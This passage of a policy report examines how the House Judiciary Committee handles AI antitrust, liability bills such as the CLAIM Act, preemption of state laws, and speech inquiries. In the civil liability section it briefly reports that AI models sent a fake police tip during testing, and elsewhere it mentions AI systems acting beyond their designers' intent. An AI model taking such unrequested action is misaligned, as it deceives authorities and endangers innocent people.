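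Opponents of regulation answer that the market doesn't look like a monopoly. Several companies sell leading models, prices have fallen quickly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched some of the best American models just over two months before the hearing. They think rules are the bigger barrier to competition, since Google can hire fifty lawyers to comply with a licensing law and a company of ten people can't. They also defend the cloud deals, because a startup that can't sell a stake to a large company may be unable to pay for computing.

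These arguments mostly concern different parts of the industry, so both could be right. Model developers can compete fiercely even if a few companies supply most of the chips. The fixed cost of compliance is a good argument against licensing, but it isn't a reason to apply merger law more leniently to a cloud company that wants to buy a model developer.

The documents members entered into the record suggest they didn't all see the choice this way. Fitzgerald submitted letters from three technology trade groups, and Nadler submitted a paper on AI and industrial policy from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large companies. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, submitted thirteen articles, most of them about immigrant founders, American science policy and China's efforts to attract researchers. His selection suggests he saw a shortage of talent as the main threat to American AI companies,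 a problem antitrust law can't do much about.

Antitrust law applies to every industry, so enforcers can challenge an AI merger or cartel without new legislation. For now, the subcommittee's influence on AI probably comes more from questioning the agencies than from writing bills. Nadler did not run for re-election in 2026, so the subcommittee will have a new Democratic leader in January.

### Civil liability

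Rule X, the House's list of committee subjects, doesn't mention tort law. Judiciary handles it as part of "judicial proceedings," and the committee's own rules assign it to the Subcommittee on the Constitution and Limited Government. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, chairs that subcommittee, and Mary Gay Scanlon, a Pennsylvania Democrat, is its ranking member. Formally, a bill belongs with the subcommittee if it changes who has to pay for an injury caused by AI or what the victim has to prove.

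In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. If officers acted on a tip like that and broke down an innocent man's door, he might want the developer to pay for the damage.

He could sue for negligence. He would have to show that the developor was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused the damage. Tech Policy Press describes the standard as what a "reasonable person" would have done. Carelessness would be hard to prove because few precedents establish how careful an AI developer has to be, as Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. The best evidence of it would also be inside the company.

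Product liability would let him argue that the model itself was defective. A manufacturer can be liable for a production defect even if it was careful. For a design defect, many courts also expect the victim to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes the claim a lot like negligence. He would also need the court to accept that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, brought over a teenager's suicide, a court let such a claim proceed on the basis that a chatbot app could be a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Bexis (2025), a product liability blogger, noted in December that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot cases. The Senate's AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such.

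Congress could also give the man a private right of action and set the standard of fault. It could require him to prove carelessness, or only that the model sent the tip and the tip led to the damage. Without such a right, a federal rule on AI agents might leave enforcement entirely to an agency, and he could get nothing even if the developer paid a fine.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service, which carried her announcement, calls it a discussion draft. Trahan circulated it for comment and did not introduce it, so it has no bill number or committee referral.

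*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would let third parties, meaning people other than the customer using an AI agent, sue the developer for harm the agent caused. The developer would be strictly liable, which means it would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. They would still have to prove their loss and connect it to the agent, but they wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company had made a mistake.

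If Trahan introduces the bill in this form, Judiciary would probably be the primary committee, because the central provision would let one private party sue another for damages, much as the DEFIANCE Act would for victims of deepfakes. Energy and Commerce could ask for an additional referral based on interstate commerce, and its claim would be much stronger if the final bill gave the FTC a role or tied liability to safety standards for agents. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce and not on Judiciary, so she has a reason to draft the bill that way. Science would have a claim if the bill required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards.

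Developer liability also has some support in the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." But he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Trahan's draft makes sense only if existing law is inadequate, and the difficulty of proving intent or carelessness suggests that it often is.

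Supporters of strict liability can also argue that the developer is in the best position to prevent the harm. It trains the model and decides when to release it, while the victim may never have heard of the model. Under a negligence rule, a developer that meets the usual standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to go beyond that standard. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too, so it might improve its safeguards or keep a risky agent off the market.

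The main objection is that developers don't control everything their models do. A bank might customize a model, run it on another company's cloud and let an employee give it a reckless instruction. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could be split among all these parties, and that open models make it harder to assign because anyone can build an agent on one. The Fulcrum summarizes proposals to protect developers when a third party misuses their tools and to avoid open-ended rules likely to produce excessive lawsuits. Small developers would be the most exposed because a single large judgment could bankrupt them.

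The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a narrower model bill to meet these objections. It would impose strict liability only on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and only for catastrophic harm. Startups, universities and ordinary users would be exempt. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own. The bill would not help the man with the broken door, because his loss was not catastrophic.

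Strict liability for developers is easiest to defend when an agent does something nobody asked for, as with the fake police tip. It is much harder to defend when a user deliberately directs an agent to cause harm, because the victim can sue that user. A bill that treated these cases differently would have a better chance with Republicans who like Bessent's argument but don't want developers to pay for their customers' crimes.

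### The Protect American AI Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican on the Judiciary Committee, introduced the Protect American AI Act, H.R. 8037, on March 24, 2026. The bill would make it harder to sue over data centers, whereas the CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue AI developers. The House referred Baumgartner's bill primarily to Judiciary and additionally to Energy and Commerce, according to Bill Sponsor's *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (2026).

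Data centers often need government permits, and opponents can sue if they think an agency did a poor environmental review before granting one. The bill would give them only 90 days to sue, limit which courts could hear the case and restrict what a judge could order, according to *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that fought the bill. Earthjustice describes this as exempting data centers from environmental law. That goes further than the bill's official title, which refers to limiting "the effect of litigation," but an agency can more easily do a poor review if nobody can effectively challenge it.

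Earthjustice also objected to the choice of committee. It suspected that the sponsors chose Judiciary to avoid notice, since few environmental groups follow that committee closely. The House Natural Resources Committee normally handles the main law on environmental reviews. But Baumgartner's bill was about lawsuits, so Judiciary's claim to jurisdiction was ordinary, whatever the sponsors' motive.

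Committee chair Jim Jordan put the bill on the agenda for a full committee markup on March 26, two days after its introduction. The White House had published its national AI framework on March 20, and Jordan had quickly backed it, according to Legis1, a congressional news service.

The committee never voted on the bill. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, announced that he would oppose it "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law," and said other Republicans were uncomfortable too. Within a day, more than 130 organizations had signed a letter against it. The committee then pulled the bill from the markup. *Republicans split on how to legislate on data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that Baumgartner blamed logistics.

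His explanation is hard to reconcile with the committee's approval of at least five other bills at the same markup. A shortage of votes is more plausible, given the margins. One of those bills passed 14 to 9, according to the legislative tracker CongressDocket, and would have failed if three members had switched sides. Earthjustice credits its own letter, which may have helped, but Democrats were likely to vote no anyway, and Jordan's problem was with his own party.

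A person familiar with the matter said at the time that the committee might soon return to the bill. In June, CongressDocket's *Protect American AI Act of 2026* (2026) still showed no action after the March 24 referral. The bill expires in January 2027, and a Democratic chair is unlikely to schedule a new version. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat on the committee, had been ready to speak against it at the markup.

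## How the committee's AI agenda differs from those of Energy and Commerce and Science

Judiciary's most distinctive AI work in the 119th Congress was an investigation into whether federal officials had pressed AI companies to suppress speech. Energy and Commerce tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Science wrote bills on research and on testing advanced models. The three committees overlap most on state law, because a federal rule overriding it could also block lawsuits, which fall under Judiciary's jurisdiction.

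### Speech

Of the three committees, only Judiciary has civil liberties on its list of subjects. Jim Jordan began the speech inquiry in the 118th Congress through a temporary panel that he also led, the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. In February 2024 the panel reported on National Science Foundation grants, some worth millions of dollars, for AI tools that it said governments and technology companies could use to censor people online. A second staff report, in December 2024, warned that the government was trying to control AI itself, according to *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, from the office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who served on the panel. A bill to change the foundation's grants would normally go to Science, but Judiciary could investigate the grants.

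In March 2025 Jordan wrote to sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, but not Elon Musk's xAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered January 2020 to January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, and singled out efforts to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination." Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* calls the requests subpoenas, but they were letters, which a company can legally decline to answer.

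The letters are evidence of what Jordan suspected, but they don't establish that any official censored an AI model. The terms he chose would also bring in much that has little to do with speech. For example, an official who asked a company why its hiring software rejected Black applicants would have been writing about algorithmic discrimination. The grants show that the government paid for research into moderation tools, but a censorship claim would need proof that someone used the tools to remove lawful speech on the government's behalf.

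The First Amendment also allows officials to criticize a company or try to persuade it, and the company may make its own model as cautious as it likes. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech for them. The most useful document for Jordan would therefore be one in which an official threatened a company with an investigation or the loss of a contract unless it changed its model's output.

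Judiciary's chair can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, without a committee vote after consulting the ranking member. Jordan has used this power in a related inquiry into foreign governments. By March 2026 the committee had subpoenaed ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, for their communications with what Jordan calls foreign censors, such as the European Commission. The companies had handed over thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Most of the ten run social networks, app stores or search engines, so much of this material probably concerns users' posts and not AI models.

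Some Democrats reject the claim of bias. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives" (Office of Sen. Markey, *Markey says Trump's AI Action Plan and Executive Order are "factually baseless and patently unconstitutional"*). He was responding to Trump's 2025 order against "woke" AI in government, which makes much the same claim as Jordan's letters. His main example was a statement by xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the company had tried to train it to appeal to the right. That is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable about their own training.

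Markey's stronger argument is that Trump's order is itself government pressure on AI models' output. Its defenders can answer that the order covers only what federal agencies buy, and that any customer may set requirements for its purchases. Still, an inquiry that covers government pressure only up to January 20, 2025 can't determine whether the current administration has applied it too.

### State AI laws

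Energy and Commerce made the first serious attempt at broad preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025, its Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws into their part of the party's budget bill, which the House passed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban after many state lawmakers and attorneys general objected, according to StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*.

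Judiciary took up the question on September 18, 2025, when Issa and Johnson's subcommittee held a hearing titled *AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?* Issa complained that there were about a thousand AI bills across the fifty states and wanted a light federal approach instead. The committee's transcript shows that the witnesses agreed more than the hearing's title suggests.

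Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argued for a national rule on training frontier models. He accepted that states may regulate how people use AI within their borders, but said only the federal government should regulate training. A pork producer can build new pens to comply with California's rules, he said, but training a second frontier model to comply with one state's rules would cost around a billion dollars. California's rules would therefore apply to everyone, including people who can't vote for its legislators.

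This argument works for only some rules on training. If California banned a training method, developers might well drop it everywhere. But if California only makes them publish a summary of their training data, they can comply without training a second model.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to first override state rules on frontier models. He then wanted it to override state requirements for AI bias audits and leave discrimination to existing civil rights law. He noted that the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York had also complained about a patchwork of state rules. David Bray of the Stimson Center, another think tank, preferred to update existing laws one field at a time, starting with those on privacy and health records.

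Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, called broad preemption "reckless" in the legal sense. AI will certainly cause harm, he said, but nobody can predict every kind, so taking away the states' power to respond would disregard an obvious risk. States wrote the laws that make companies tell people about data breaches, and Congress never passed a general privacy law. Richards also doubted that anyone could define AI well enough to write a general preemption law.

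When Johnson asked where states should lead, Richards pointed to how AI is used more than how it is created, and gave employment discrimination and consumer protection as examples. Frazier had already conceded much of this. They disagreed mainly about whether states may regulate how companies build models.

Johnson raised the objection that falls most clearly within Judiciary's jurisdiction. Much of the law on negligence and defective products is common law, which judges develop case by case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" also overrode duties under common law. Johnson warned that a careless AI statute could do the same and end suits like Megan Garcia's against Character.AI over her son's suicide. Families like hers could then lose their claims without gaining a federal right to sue.

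Johnson acknowledged that Congress can avoid this result by saying in the statute that common law claims survive. Some Republicans on the committee also want such protections. Ben Cline of Virginia said any pause on state AI laws would have to leave general laws, such as copyright, in force.

Jamie Raskin argued against the preemption plan by quoting at length from a letter in which seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. He said he had heard little evidence that broad preemption would solve the problem of compliance costs. Lou Correa was more impatient with both sides and said the bigger problem was that Congress couldn't act at all.

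The White House published its national AI framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a single national approach. Jordan and Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, both welcomed it. Energy and Commerce would probably be the primary committee for such a bill because it has jurisdiction over interstate commerce. Judiciary would have a strong claim to an additional referral if the bill limited suits in state courts, and a weaker one if it expressly preserved them.

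### Testing advanced models

Judiciary has done much less on the safety of frontier models, mostly because of the limits of its jurisdiction. Testing a model before release is a technical and regulatory question, but it falls to Judiciary when a bill makes the result grounds for prosecution or a lawsuit.

The Science Committee has written the most legislation on testing. On June 25, 2026, it approved ten AI bills at one markup. The main one, H.R. 9363, would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. No statute establishes CAISI now, so a future administration could close or redirect it fairly easily. The bill, which the Science Committee approved unanimously, would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*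 (2026).

The members disagreed mostly about money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, twice the maximum CAISI could receive in 2026. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment. Chair Brian Babin of Texas supported an increase but did not want to settle the figure yet. The bill would not itself provide the money, because Congress appropriates funds in separate bills.

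The Science Committee also voted 29 to 0 for H.R. 2385, the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers and students access to computing power and data. Several of the other bills would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance, for example on documenting models and reporting their flaws. The committee can fund or recommend a test but has no general authority over companies that ignore the advice.

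House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists H.R. 8893, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The bill's main purpose is research and standards for tracing where digital content came from, so Science had good grounds to take it up, even though the title sounds like Energy and Commerce's work. Any of the ten bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

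The Great American AI Act would go further by putting legal duties on developers. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. None of the six was on the Judiciary Committee at the time of its September 2025 hearing.

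The draft's safety rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Outside auditors licensed through CAISI would check compliance twice a year. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

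In return, the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. These include California's law on disclosing training data, and losing it would hurt copyright owners. States could still regulate how people use AI, a division close to the one Frazier and Richards had each described. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal safety standards.

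Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go beyond the federal rules. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the draft but thought the audits might expose trade secrets. The three-year limit addresses part of Carson's objection, but it would help little if AI changed as much in the next three years as in the last three.

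The subjects of the draft's provisions suggest how the House would divide it:

| Provision in the draft | Committee with the best claim |
|---|---|
| Override of state laws on AI development | Energy and Commerce |
| Safety plans and audits for frontier developers | Energy and Commerce, with Science for CAISI's part |
| CAISI and shared research computing | Science |
| Penalties for financial crimes committed with AI, and for using AI to impersonate a federal official | Judiciary |
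| Antitrust protection for companies that share information on cyber threats | Judiciary, for the antitrust part |
| Study of agencies' contacts with AI platforms about content and model outputs | Energy and Commerce or Judiciary |

The criminal penalties are the clearest case because they resemble the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which the House referred to Judiciary. The draft would also extend an existing antitrust protection through fiscal 2035. The study would examine many of the same issues as Jordan's speech inquiry, but the Commerce Department would conduct it, and a court might never see the results.

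The safety rules don't depend on these Judiciary provisions, so if the committee became an obstacle, the sponsors could remove the criminal penalties and the antitrust extension and keep the rest. Judiciary's interest in the preemption clause would be harder to remove, because someone would have to decide how the clause affects negligence suits over how a company trained its model.

### Members who connect the committees

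Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is the most important link between Judiciary and Science. She is Science's ranking member and also sits on Judiciary and its courts subcommittee. In June she withdrew an amendment to the CAISI bill but won approval for her rewrite of another bill, on training people to build trustworthy AI. At Judiciary's preemption hearing she submitted a letter from California's privacy agency. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, also sits on both committees and wrote the version of the AI flaw-reporting bill that Science approved.

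Ted Lieu, who also sits on Judiciary, led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. It published a 273-page report in December 2024 (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, 2025). A task force can't amend or report a bill, so its members had to take their proposals back to the standing committees. On November 18, 2026, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House (Political Wire, *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair*, 2026). He will have more influence over which AI bills the party promotes, but probably less time to write them.

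Obernolte sits on both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, which helps explain why his draft is strongest on their subjects.

### Jordan, Raskin and the new majority

Raskin, who taught constitutional law before entering Congress, became Judiciary's ranking member in January 2025 after Jerrold Nadler gave up the post. He talks about civil liberties as much as Jordan does, but they worry about different uses of government power. Jordan has concentrated on officials who might press a company to change its AI's output. At the September 2025 hearing, Raskin asked whether the government has unlimited power to watch citizens with AI, and he wanted laws on deepfakes and on discrimination by AI systems.

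Jordan and Raskin also differ on regulation. Jordan backed the White House framework and tried to advance a bill limiting lawsuits over data centers. Raskin doubts that safety rules slow innovation, and he compared AI law to building a road rather than setting a speed limit on it. He also asked what standard of care AI platforms should owe their users, which is the central question in any liability bill. He would probably be more open than Jordan to a bill like Trahan's CLAIM Act.

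On November 13, 2026, Raskin asked House Democrats to make him chair. Zimmermann (2026), in *Raskin asks colleagues to back him for House Judiciary Committee chairman*, calls this a natural step for the ranking member, and Democrats usually promote their ranking members. The result did not appear to be public by early December. In his letter, Raskin promised to "restore the rule of law" and to legislate against corruption, according to Political Wire's *Raskin Asks Colleagues to Support Him as Judiciary Chair* (2026). The priorities quoted in that article did not include AI, and investigations of the Trump administration could easily take up most of the committee's time.

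Lofgren is seeking the Science chair and has promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for Speaker (Green, *Democrats nominate Jeffries to be House speaker, a historic first*, 2026). If the House elects him in January, committee referrals will be made in his name. Jeffries used to sit on Judiciary and sponsored a copyright bill there, so he knows its jurisdictional claims well, but the Parliamentarian will still make most referral decisions.

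The Democrats' plans for 2027 would give all three committees work. Democrats want to protect consumers from electricity costs tied to data centers, require independent tests of advanced AI, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Energy and Commerce has the best claim to electricity costs. It would probably share testing with Science, and Judiciary should get most of the liability work. Trahan plans to pursue testing and liability. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argues that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 election to deliver.

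Any such bill would probably need Trump's signature, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Democrats also won the Senate, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expect. He thought a crisis could build enough support, or that Democrats could add AI rules to bills Congress has to pass each year. The second route would favor narrow provisions, because a broad liability law would give opponents a reason to hold up the whole bill.

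A committee can investigate without the President's agreement. In October 2026 Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security and AI systems that had acted in ways their designers didn't intend. The Democrats had no subpoena power, so the companies could decline to answer. From January a Democratic chair of Judiciary could demand the same records and make AI executives testify under oath. Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants that testimony.

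If an executive defied a subpoena, the House could vote to hold them in contempt. Trump's Justice Department would then decide whether to prosecute, and a civil suit to enforce the subpoena could take years. Most companies negotiate over what they hand over, so a chair who asks for specific incident reports or test results will probably learn more than one who asks for everything.
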